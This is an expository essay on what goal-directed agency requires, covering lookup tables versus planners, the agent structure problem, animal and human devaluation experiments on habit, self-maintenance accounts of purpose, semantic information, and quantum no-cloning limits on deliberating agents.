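Suppose we run a planner on every situation it could meet and list the action it chooses in each. A device that looks up its situation in the list and performs the matching action will behave exactly as the planner does, without simulating anything. This works for any planner that has finitely many possible inputs and runs for a limited time. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a cheap memory chip can store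 a perfect move for each.

Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table will not work for realistic agents in complex environments, because it would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the buses, the timing and the agent's goals. If the best way to get to campus depended on 30 yes-or-no features, the table would need 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. A different goal, such as getting there as cheaply as possible, would need another table of the same size.

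A table covering every combination of 30 features would be easy to store but hard to fill in. A choice between walking and the bus takes one bit, so the whole table would fit into about 134 megabytes, much less than a phone holds. But working out one entry per second would take 34 years, and someone who tried to learn the entries from experience might never meet the same combination twice. Each extra feature doubles the table, so with 300 features it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

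A table of stored answers has no principled answer for a goal that isn't in it. Adlam and colleagues say it can only interpolate, or guess from similar entries, and that this goes wrong when features interact. Suppose walking in the rain scores −5, and an umbrella raises the score to +5 by keeping the person dry. Wind makes no difference to someone without an umbrella, who gets soaked anyway. Adding these effects gives +5 for walking in wind and rain with an umbrella. A person who imagined the walk would realise that the wind would blow the umbrella inside out, which brings the score back to −5.

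Adlam and colleagues argue that a function that always selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. They conclude that a system can choose well across a wide range of circumstances only if it has, in effect, a world-model and keeps using it as it acts.

That conclusion is too strong, because a function can pick the best action without containing any predictions. With the utilities from Section 1, the person should walk whenever the chance of rain is below 0.5. This one-line rule covers every possible forecast, yet it contains no prediction of how wet the person would get. Ruling out enormous tables therefore leaves both short rules and world-models as possibilities.

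Short rules do badly when the goal changes. If the person comes to value exercise at +9 instead of +5, the switching point moves to 0.9, but the one-line rule contains no information from which to work that out. A better rule would take the value of exercise, e, as an input: walk if the chance of rain is below e/10. This handles any value of exercise, but not a new concern such as a heavy parcel. Each further input would bring the rule closer to the expected utility calculation it was meant to replace. Adlam and colleagues similarly accept that, outside quantum physics, the difference between a fixed function and a system that models its environment is a matter of degree.

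The argument shows that tables are impractical in a complicated world, not that they are impossible. That is enough to tell us what to expect inside an animal that copes with many situations and needs, but not what pursuing a goal always requires, because some tables are practical. The table for noughts and crosses blocks its opponent's lines and completes its own in game after game, although nothing in it represents winning. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, a planner given the new rules would play differently at once, whereas the table would keep completing lines.

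### From successful behaviour to inner structure

We can also start from a system that succeeds and ask what must be inside it. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, describes the "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. This structure consists of a world-model, a planner and some representation of the system's values. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and it became better known when John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on it.

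*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) quotes Thomas Kwa's version of a hoped-for theorem. The theorem would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states very likely has an internal world-model and a search process. This probability would approach 1 as the system gets larger or better at optimising.

Wentworth adds that the system must steer robustly, a condition that Kwa's wording omits. Without it, counterexamples are easy to find. For instance, a virus has no world-model, but it steers many distant bodies into coughing as it spreads through a population. This steering isn't robust, because a virus that stays the same stops spreading once people acquire immunity and develop vaccines. A virus that evolves around the vaccine is harder to judge, since the lineage adapts although no single virus plans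 anything.

The conjecture is about a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Wentworth wants the search process to be a subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system only by receiving a problem and returning a plan, and wants the world-model to be similarly self-contained. Proving that a system behaves as if it had these parts is not enough, so the good regulator theorem falls short, as do the theorems in Section 5 that recover a model from an agent's policy.

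Lookup tables are one obstacle to proving the conjecture, because for any successful agent there could be a table that does the same thing. We could exclude them by limiting the length of a system's description. If the system receives one of two observations at each step, there are about 1.07 billion possible sequences after 30 steps, and a short program can't list a response to each. We might then score each policy's structure from 0 for a plain table to 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem would be that every policy scores at least 1 − ε if its description is at most n bits long and its performance after t steps is within δ of the best possible, where ε shrinks as t grows and δ falls. This is only the outline of a theorem, because the structure score has no agreed definition.

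The length limit must also be high enough to allow a planner, and even then a short program can succeed without planning. For example, a robot that always keeps its left side against the wall will find the exit of any maze without loops. This rule works in infinitely many mazes, and the robot needs neither a map nor a plan. So the conjecture can be true only for environments varied enough that simple rules like this one fail.

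The other obstacle is that a system may do the work of a model and a planner without having separate parts for them. Imagine a commuter who doesn't estimate the chance of rain. The commuter remembers walking on ten days with forecasts like today's, eight of them wet, and averages how those walks turned out:

((8 × −5) + (2 × 5)) / 10 = −3

This is the same −3 that the expected utility formula gave in Section 1. But the commuter stores no probability of rain and no separate value for getting wet, because the single number −3 combines the two. This system therefore has no world-model stored separately from its values. A theorem in favor of separating them would have to show that separate parts use fewer resources than a mixture, or are more robust.

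Wentworth sets a higher standard for refuting the conjecture than for proving it. A proof could use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a refutation would have to cover all of them. Showing that the conjecture fails for arbitrary programs in arbitrary environments would prove little, since real environments have structure, such as a limit on how fast influences can travel. That seems fair for a research prize, but it also means the conjecture could remain unrefuted despite many counterexamples.

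### Changing what the outcome is worth

The commuter's stored average and a full deliberation give the same answer until the commuter's values change. Suppose the commuter buys a good raincoat and no longer minds the rain. A commuter who deliberates replaces the −10 for rain with 0, finds that walking is worth +5 in any weather, and walks. A commuter who relies on the stored average takes the bus, because the average is still −3. Only new walks can change the average, so it stays at −3 as long as the commuter keeps taking the bus.

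Psychologists use this difference to find out whether an animal's action is goal-directed. Their standard test is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. In 1981 they trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats received the pellets and the injection at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. In the last stage of such a test, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

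Withholding the pellets is essential because a rat that pressed and got a pellet that now tasted disgusting could learn from that to press less, even if it had never pressed in order to get pellets. When no pellets come, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Comparison with the rats that had pellets and illness at different times shows whether a drop in pressing is just an effect of having been ill.

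De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that, to pass the devaluation test, an animal must know that the action produces the outcome. It must also be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs and use that evaluation to decide whether to act. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but they do not stop entirely, which suggests that some of their pressing is not aimed at getting the food.

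*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates this experiment. The simulated animal earns a reward of 1 if it presses the lever and then goes to the food tray, and nothing if it does either alone. Pairing the food with poison changes its value to −1. An animal that plans can work out that pressing the lever now leads to food worth −1, and so not press it. An animal that has only a stored value for pressing will continue, because it learned that value when the food was worth 1.

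### Changing whether the action matters

The second test, contingency degradation, weakens the causal link between pressing and eating but leaves the food as attractive as ever. Blaisdell (2008) discusses it together with devaluation as a way of separating goal-directed behaviour from habit.

Suppose a rat has a 0.1 chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance in any second when it doesn't. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance is also 0.1 in seconds without a press. The food tastes the same and follows presses as often as before, but pressing no longer raises the chance of food. A rat that presses because doing so raises that chance should slow down, while a rat whose pressing depends only on how often food has followed a press should continue as before.

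To pass, the rat has to compare what happens when it presses the lever with what happens when it doesn't. This takes a little causal knowledge and some experience of not pressing, because a rat that never pauses cannot discover that the pellets would have come anyway.

Experimenters can use both tests on the same animals, as in *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*, a study of mice given a stress hormone. After limited training, untreated mice worked less for a devalued food, while treated mice showed no significant reduction. The paper concludes that the hormone made the treated mice insensitive to devaluation. But a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference in the effect of devaluation (p = 0.302). The effect may be about the same size in both groups even though it was significant in only one, so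 this result is weak evidence that the treated mice were insensitive to devaluation.

### Habit

Adams first found that rats given much more training often keep pressing for a devalued food, and later studies replicated this. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger it whether or not the animal still wants the result. The usual explanation is that animals have both a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that repetition shifts control towards habit. In experiments, damage to different parts of a rat's brain affects the two systems separately, which supports this view.

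The shift makes sense as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Planning uses up-to-date values but takes time, whereas a stored value is available at once. After long training in a stable environment, the stored value is nearly always right, so planning would take longer and rarely change the choice. But limited memory makes it impractical to store an answer for every situation, as the 30-feature example showed, so an animal short of both time and memory might be expected to plan in some situations and use stored answers in others.

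Repetition alone does not always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed a lever for alcohol for at least 100 sessions. They still pressed less right after free access to alcohol than after sucrose. Between the 50th session and the later test, some rats became less sensitive to this devaluation, while others became more sensitive.

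The way these rats earned alcohol may have affected the results. They were on a ratio schedule, which delivers a reward after an average of three presses. A rat that goes from 60 presses a minute to 120 doubles its rewards from 20 a minute to 40, so the connection between effort and reward is clear. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. If that time averages 10 seconds, a rat collects just under 6 rewards a minute at either speed. De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules make animals less sensitive to devaluation.

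Animals can also be insensitive to devaluation early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats on an interval schedule did not adjust to devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions, but did after 16. Long practice cannot explain the failure after two sessions, so an animal that fails the devaluation test has not necessarily formed a habit. The rats may not yet have learned which food the lever produced.

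### Five attempts to create habits in people

Only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people insensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, with 31 participants. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, using four tasks, and failed each time.

| Task | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
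| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 key presses | About 8,600 key presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 key presses | About 11,400 key presses |

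In the shock experiment, a white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing the pedal on the same side prevented it. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that no more shocks would come there. Pressing to protect that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. People who had practised 33 times with each signal did not adjust significantly less than people who had practised twice. The noise experiment gave a borderline result (p = 0.062), but the pattern did not fit habit learning, because the group with the most training adjusted about as well as the group with the least.

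In the coin task, the researchers announced a stock market crash that turned some coins into losses. Participants then had one second to respond to each picture. Time pressure should favour habits, yet participants did no worse with pictures they had seen 160 times than with those seen 32 times.

The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they wanted no more. In New York, the group that trained for one day reduced its pressing for that snack by 0.24 presses per second, and the group that trained for three days reduced it by 0.40. If longer training had formed a habit, the three-day group would have reduced its pressing less than the one-day group. In each of the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as probable if the amount of training made no difference to the effect of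 devaluation as if it did. For the shock experiment the ratio was below two, which is hardly evidence either way.

These results are compatible with people having habits. Participants in every experiment kept responding to some extent for things that were no longer worth having, but longer training did not make them do so more. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people can plan well enough to override their habits in a quiet laboratory. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made planning harder. The instructions also differed slightly. Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than others did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room.

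A deeper limitation of the devaluation test is that it measures only the balance between planning and habit. A person who keeps working for something worthless may have an unusually strong habit or an unusually weak ability to plan, and either would produce the same behaviour in the test. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that compared the test with a separate learning task. People who relied more on a model of that task adjusted better to devaluation, but how much they relied on stored values made no difference. This suggests that the test is better at detecting planning than habit.

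An animal that can plan does not have to do so every time it acts. An overtrained rat presses a lever out of habit, but it may still choose its route to the water by planning. The tests apply to one action at one stage of training, so a single habit does not show that the animal has no goals.

### Testing a thermostat

A thermostat can seem to pass the devaluation test without any knowledge of heating. If we try to devalue warmth by turning its dial from 20°C down to 15°C in a room at 17°C, it stops calling for heat immediately, without retraining, because the dial changes the temperature at which it switches. A rat, by contrast, has to combine the new value of the food with what it knows about the lever.

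In Levine's example, a thermostat's signal for heat turns on an air conditioner instead. When the room is at 17°C and the dial is set to 20°C, the signal is on and the air conditioner cools the room. If we turn the dial down to 15°C, the signal goes off and the cooling stops, even though the room is now warmer than the target. The thermostat responds to the new target, but its response does not depend on what its signal does to the room.

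Contingency degradation gives a clearer result. If a neighbour's heating keeps the room at 18°C whether or not the boiler runs, a thermostat set to 20°C will call for heat indefinitely, because it cannot detect that the boiler makes no difference.

A thermostat could instead store two averages: the change in temperature per step with its signal on, and the change with it off. It could then predict the next temperature under each option and choose the one that brings the room closer to the set point, leaving the signal off if the predictions are equal. If it also tried each option occasionally to keep the averages up to date, it would stop calling for heat in the neighbour's building and would learn to reverse its signal when connected to an air conditioner. It would also be deliberating in the sense that Adlam and colleagues describe, using a world-model that consists of the two averages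 and a temperature.

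## Whether the goal must be the system's own

The thermostat that stores two averages and picks the better option meets the conditions in both of Section 1's lists, at least in a rudimentary way. But if it chooses badly, the person in the room gets cold, while the thermostat lasts just as well at 5°C as at 20°C. One may conclude that warmth is the owner's goal and that the thermostat is only a means to it, like a blanket. A better model or a longer memory would make the thermostat a more effective means without making warmth its own goal.

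Some people object to any list of things a system must compute to have goals, because they think a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. Barandiaran and Rama would call an artefact goal-directed if it works toward an end chosen by a designer or user, but they reserve "teleological" and "purposeful" for systems that have to keep maintaining themselves and could fail to.

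### Systems that rebuild their own parts

The organisational account tries to explain how anything could be good or bad for a system that has no owner. A living cell's enzymes and membrane wear out, so the cell has to keep making new ones. The chemical reactions that do this depend on the existing enzymes to speed them up and on the existing membrane to hold the ingredients together. If this cycle stops, the cell disintegrates. A supply of sugar is therefore good for the cell and a hole in its membrane is bad for it, whatever any observer wants.

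Theorists call enzymes and membranes constraints because they channel the flow of matter and energy. A system has closure of constraints if its own processes rebuild the constraints those processes depend on. Such a system still takes in food from outside. Organs get their functions from a similar mutual dependence. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need it to, and the heart needs them in turn. Barandiaran and Rama add that these needs also determine how fast each part should work. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster.

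A candle flame fails this test. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it also depends on a wick, which it burns instead of replacing. *A Matter of Time* excludes flames and vortices because neither produces or repairs the constraints that sustain it.

Some chemical reactions are harder to exclude. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects that organisational accounts also cover lifeless processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction produces the substance that speeds it up. Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, argues that self-production does not by itself explain how things come to have significance for an organism. The organism must also be adaptive, meaning that it regulates itself in relation to the conditions it needs to survive. A bacterium that digested the sugar around it until none was left would produce itself for a while, but one that swam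 away as the sugar ran low would also be adaptive. *Living systems*, which compares two closely related schools, points out that even theorists of self-producing systems disagree about whether living things need to be described in terms of purpose.

### Why agency might require anticipation

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

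- Autonomy: the system produces and maintains the constraints it needs in order to continue.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation steers it towards states that keep it viable.
- Agency: an internal structure that the system itself maintains adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of what may happen later.
- Open-endedness: the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as relevant to it.

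Their "goal-directedness" is narrower than the ordinary word because the only basic goal it allows is to remain viable. They do not present the four conditions as stages that every lineage passes through. A virus outside a host, for example, lacks autonomy because it does not rebuild its own constraints, but inside a cell it can take part in processes that resemble agency.

López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation for agency because a system can compensate for disturbances just by returning to an attractor. An animal that shivers when cold is correcting something that has already gone wrong, whereas one that stores food in autumn is acting before the shortage arrives. They also argue that self-maintenance already involves the future in a primitive way. Parts decay and get replaced at different rates, and each replacement has to be ready before the old part fails. If an enzyme lasts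 ten hours and a new one takes two hours to make, the cell must start making the new one by the eighth hour.

A cell could meet that deadline by making enzymes at a constant rate, which hardly counts as anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that anticipation in their sense needs no separate predictor, so they need another way to distinguish it from good timing. They propose disrupting the internal structure thought to produce the anticipation, controlling for general damage, and testing whether the system gets worse at acting in ways that keep it viable later. A cell with a constant production rate should do badly when a change in conditions requires advance preparation.

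López-Díaz and Gershenson object that someone else supplies the thermostat's sensor, switch and standard of success. They suggest a "Semantic Closure Index", which measures what share of the parts linking signals to actions is maintained by the system itself, with more weight on parts that matter more to its viability. A robot that relied equally on a camera and a motor controller, but could rebuild only the camera, would score 0.5. A thermostat scores 0 however well it predicts the temperature. The index does not favour living matter, and they say a synthetic system could count as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, norms and anticipatory controls.

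### Goals as passing attractors

People want things much more specific than staying viable. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect these everyday goals to self-maintenance, starting from the attractor account in Section 2. They point out that if a goal is simply an attractor, no agent can ever fail, because wherever it ends up was its goal. Every organism's ultimate goal would then be to die. Goals also disappear once we reach them, as thirst does after a drink, whereas a ball stays at the bottom of its bowl.

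They therefore treat a goal as a temporary attractor, which shapes behaviour until the agent satisfies or abandons it and then gives way to another. Goals also nest inside one another. In their example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but the drink could come from the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café. If one source fails, the guest tries another. If they all fail, the guest has to give up on ginger ale and serve the larger goal, such as feeling at ease with friends, another way. The top goal is self-maintenance, which covers both the guest's body and a web of habits that support one another and make up an identity.

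On this account, purposeful behaviour has to meet three requirements. It must start in relation to the goal, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it. It must adjust to disturbances and obstacles. And what happens at the end must depend on whether the agent has succeeded. A washing machine stuck in an endless cycle fails the third requirement, because it keeps running whether or not the clothes are clean.

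Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. In other experiments, infants changed direction when someone moved the box they were heading for, and they looked more at the people around them just after searching in the wrong place. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant does want the toy, but that a habit of reaching towards A competes with its memory of seeing the toy at B.

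This explains well how behaviour can be both purposeful and mistaken, but the infant experiments provide no evidence that a purposeful system must also maintain itself. A robot could change direction when a box moved, register that it had found nothing and try the other box. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that the robot was purposeful, because success and failure would not affect its own organisation.

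The account also does not easily explain goals that no one can reach, such as the lost city in Section 2. Barandiaran and Rama describe a musician who trains for years to play in a famous hall that has since closed down. They say the hall can still act as an attractor, although no path leads there. Something in the musician, such as a memory or image of the hall, must be guiding the training, and we can describe what it does without mentioning self-maintenance.

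### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a way to calculate a system's stake in the world. They measure how much the system's chance of persisting depends on its correlations with its surroundings. We let the system and its environment run normally, then scramble the correlations between them, run both again for the same length of time, and compare how well the system lasted in each case. The difference is the value of the information to the system.

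Birds that hide food in a forest remember where they put it. If we moved each bird to a different bird's part of the forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how many crumbled. Hurricanes swapped between patches of warm sea would also be doing about as well an hour later. The measure separates birds from hurricanes, unlike the measures of robustness in Section 2.

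Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main example has five places in a row, with food equally likely to be in any of them. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and stores the food's true location as its target. It moves one place per step towards the target and eats any food within one place of it. If it has not eaten after five steps, it dies. This agent always survives unless the food spoils, which has a small chance of happening.

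Now suppose we replace the target with a random one. Food at places 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent still eats. If the food is at place 1, the agent finds it only if the random target is 1 or 2, and it starves with probability 3/5. The same goes for food at place 5. The chance of starving is therefore

(1/5 × 3/5) + (1/5 × 3/5) = 0.24

and the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.76. Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure persistence by low entropy instead of survival, because a system that stays in a small set of viable states must have low entropy. On that measure, the information is worth 22.1 bits. Most of this comes from the risk of death, since they suppose that the agent's matter can take vastly more arrangements when it is dead.

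The agent stores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the location of the food, but it could confuse places 2, 3 and 4 without any loss. It only needs to distinguish "far left", "within reach" and "far right", which takes 1.37 bits because their probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information that matters to a system's survival semantic information, and these 1.37 bits are the agent's. They tentatively propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

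Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, found a similar cut-off in a more realistic simulation. Their forager burns fuel as it moves in a straight line, and it turns only when its sensor detects food. They added random errors to the direction of its turns and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 levels of error. Errors up to a critical level had little or no effect on how long the forager lived, but beyond that level its expected lifetime fell sharply. Small errors do little harm because the forager doesn't have to head straight for the food. For example, if it detects food 10 units away and collects anything within 1 unit of its path, it can be up to 5.7 degrees off course and still reach the food, so a more accurate sensor would give it more information but no more food.

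### What the measure leaves to the researcher

If we shuffled the readings of a thousand thermostats so that each received the temperature of another one's room, many rooms would become uncomfortable, but the thermostats would last just as long. Their information therefore has no value to them, as the ownership objection predicts.

But suppose the owners throw out any thermostat that lets the room get cold. If 98% of thermostats normally survive the winter, and only 30% survive when we shuffle their readings, the information has a value of 0.68. By this measure the thermostats now have a large stake in the room's temperature, although nothing inside them has changed. On the organisational account, López-Díaz and Gershenson could answer that the thermostats still do nothing to rebuild themselves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can't give that answer, because their definition covers any physical system,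 however it persists.

The result also depends on which places we swap hurricanes between. Hurricanes score low because Kolchinsky and Wolpert swap them only between warm seas. If we swapped air over the Caribbean with air over a desert and waited several days, the displaced hurricanes would die out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher chooses the starting conditions, the timescale and the boundary of the system. They suggest making these choices less subjective by choosing the ones that give the most semantic information, but that might make hurricanes look more like agents.

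The researcher also decides what counts as persisting. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit this, but they argue that survival is a more neutral standard than most, because it applies to everything from rocks to galaxies and because an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. The second reason shows that survival is a useful means to most goals, but not that it is the goal.

### Two brains with the same score

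Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, looks for ownership in how a system's parts affect one another. Animats are simulated creatures. These lived in a world 16 units wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat scored by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. Fifty separate populations of animats, whose brains started with no connections, evolved for 60,000 generations, with higher scorers more likely to reproduce.

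Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores. In six of them, the brains had feedback connections, so some elements could affect each other. In others, signals passed only forwards from the sensors to the motors. An observer could describe any perfect animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and the description would fit its behaviour every time.

Albantakis argues that this description gives no information about goals that the animat has for itself. The argument relies on integrated information theory, developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory's measure, Φ, is roughly the least information about a system's own past and future states that could be lost by cutting the system into parts. In a brain whose signals only go forwards, no later element affects the first, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and Φ is zero. Two hidden elements that constrain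 each other have a Φ above zero. Albantakis concludes that the brain with feedback contains a unified entity with its own causal borders, while the feedforward brain is only "a cascade of switches" with no self to have a goal.

Even in the feedback brain, the entity consists of only two hidden elements and excludes the sensors and motors. Albantakis expects intrinsic goals to require an enormous number of mechanisms, and does not claim that this entity has goals. Albantakis claims that integration is necessary for intrinsic goals, so success at a task cannot show that a system has them.

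Anyone who rejects integrated information theory can accept all the experiment's results and conclude only that two kinds of circuit can do the same job. Section 7 reached a similar conclusion about planners and tables without assuming anything about Φ. Albantakis also accepts that a network without feedback could perform any task if it had enough elements and time. If so, Φ need not affect what a system can achieve. It may still be a clue to how a system works, because the animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder task with four sizes of block. Albantakis's explanation is that feedback lets a small network do more. That is a reason to expect integration in capable animals, but not to think that a goal belongs to a system only if its parts are integrated.

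A system can also be integrated without maintaining itself. The animat with feedback is integrated, but it does not repair itself, and the programmer's scoring rule determines whether it has descendants. On the organisational account, it would therefore have no goals, just as a thermostat has none.

### Goals that work against survival

A hunger striker knows where the food is and stays away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that behaves like this, moving away from its food. Its information has a value of −13.7 bits, because it would do better to wander at random and sometimes come across the food. They call such behaviour "pathological" and count it as a way of misrepresenting the world. That may be right for a mutant bacterium that swims away from food, but the hunger striker has made no mistake about the food and is pursuing a goal with unusual determination.

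Barandiaran and Rama can reply that the striker is maintaining an identity as a campaigner, even if this destroys the body. But a strike that ends in death also ends that identity. The reply also makes the account much less restrictive. A robot might have many learned routines that strengthen with use and depend on one another, as human habits do. If a web of habits can ground goals even when it works against the body that supports it, it is hard to see why such a robot would also need to repair its own wiring to have goals.

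A defender could say instead that a system must maintain itself to have any goals, but that once it does, its goals can be anything. This allows for the hunger striker, but self-maintenance then no longer explains why one outcome is a goal and another is not, which was the account's main attraction. Self-maintenance is also not the only possible source of success and failure, since a system with a stored success condition (Section 6) can fall short of its goal too.

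### A thermostat with something to lose

We can test how much a stake in survival adds by giving one to the thermostat that learns and compares two averages. Suppose we move its only battery to a cold corner of the room, where the battery will fail permanently if the temperature drops below 5°C. The thermostat's survival now depends on what it does, and scrambling its readings would shorten its life. But it stores the same averages, makes the same predictions and sends the same signals as before. If moving the battery gave it a goal, two devices could choose by exactly the same process and only one of them would be pursuing anything.

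López-Díaz and Gershenson would say that the battery is not enough, because the thermostat's target still comes from a dial. Suppose we built a thermostat that repaired its own parts and worked out from its own needs how warm the room should be. We could reasonably say that warmth was good for this thermostat, as sugar is good for a cell. The ownership objection is right that an ordinary thermostat has no needs of its own that a warm room would serve, but having such needs is different from being able to warm the room by predicting, comparing and choosing.

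The origin of the target also matters little. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject theories that define meaning by a system's evolutionary past, such as the view that a black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at black spots fed its ancestors. They want a definition that depends only on what the system and its environment do now. By the same reasoning, the fact that a designer chose a thermostat's target doesn't settle whether the thermostat pursues it. People also take on goals that others have chosen. A taxi driver goes where the passenger asks and may have no interest in the place. The driver accepts the trip for money, but getting there when a bridge is closed takes knowledge of the streets and a preference for arriving, and a driverless taxi needs those too.

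## What the physics must allow: copying, comparing and selecting

The thermostat that compares two averages has to use each temperature reading twice, once to predict the result with the heating on and once with it off. This is easy because reading a number from an ordinary memory leaves it in place. Adlam and colleagues point out that each such use involves copying, though few people would describe it that way. For example, someone who looks up the population of California to estimate its energy consumption, and again to estimate its banana consumption, has copied the figure twice.

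An agent that deliberates has to copy information from its surroundings into its world-model without using up what it models. It then has to copy the model for each action it considers. Quantum physics restricts both kinds of copying.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two states that a measurement can always tell apart, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition of them, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. (In general a and b are complex, but real numbers are enough here.) If we measure whether the qubit is in |0⟩ or |1⟩, we get 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². The measurement usually destroys the superposition, so we can't find a and b by measuring a single qubit. For a pair of qubits, |01⟩ means that the first is in |0⟩ and the second in |1⟩.

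The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis, a set of perfectly distinguishable states from which we can build all the others. A qubit has many bases. For example, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 form another, and a different measurement can always tell them apart.

A quantum system's state changes linearly as long as nothing outside measures or disturbs it. A process that turns |0⟩ into A and |1⟩ into B must therefore turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into aA + bB.

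Now suppose a machine copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly onto a blank qubit that starts in |0⟩. It turns |00⟩ into |00⟩ and |10⟩ into |11⟩. If we give it a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, linearity requires the output to be

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

but two separate copies of the original would be in the state

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The machine's output matches two real copies only if a or b is zero. With a = b = 1/√2, measuring two real copies would give different results half the time, but measuring the machine's two qubits always gives the same result for both. The machine's qubits are entangled, so neither has a superposition of its own.

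Wootters and Zurek proved the no-cloning theorem in 1982: no machine can perfectly copy a qubit that might be in any state. A machine can still copy qubits perfectly if we know that each will arrive in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and we could build a similar machine for any other basis.

### World-models made of qubits

Adlam and colleagues imagine a purely quantum agent, one that nothing measures or disturbs, in surroundings where systems may be in any state. It cannot copy the states it finds there. It could swap a qubit from its surroundings into its memory, but its model would then describe a state that is no longer in the surroundings. Other ways of sensing have drawbacks too. *Information gain and measurement disturbance for quantum agents* (Pang, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with a quantum memory can learn more about a system than any classical measurement would reveal,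 but that it disturbs the system more.

An agent that has a single qubit to reason with also cannot try two actions on it separately. If it applies both in superposition, it gets (x + y)/√2, where x and y are the two results. This is the same state as (y + x)/√2, so the agent cannot tell from it which action led to which result. Giving the actions unequal weights does not help, because the weights depend on the basis, and the agent doesn't know which basis to use.

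To see whether copying is the only obstacle, Adlam and colleagues then give the agent surroundings full of qubits that are all in the same unknown state, which they admit is unrealistic. The agent can now use one qubit for each action it tests and still have others left to act on, so it can build a model and evaluate its options. The researchers argue that it still can't reliably carry out the best action.

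### Applying the better of two actions

Suppose the agent's goal is to put a qubit into |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It takes three qubits in the same unknown state and tests both options by leaving the first alone and flipping the second. If these two end in |01⟩, leaving the qubit alone worked and flipping did not, so the agent leaves the third alone. If they end in |10⟩, it flips the third. When the unknown state is |0⟩ or |1⟩, the third qubit always ends in |0⟩.

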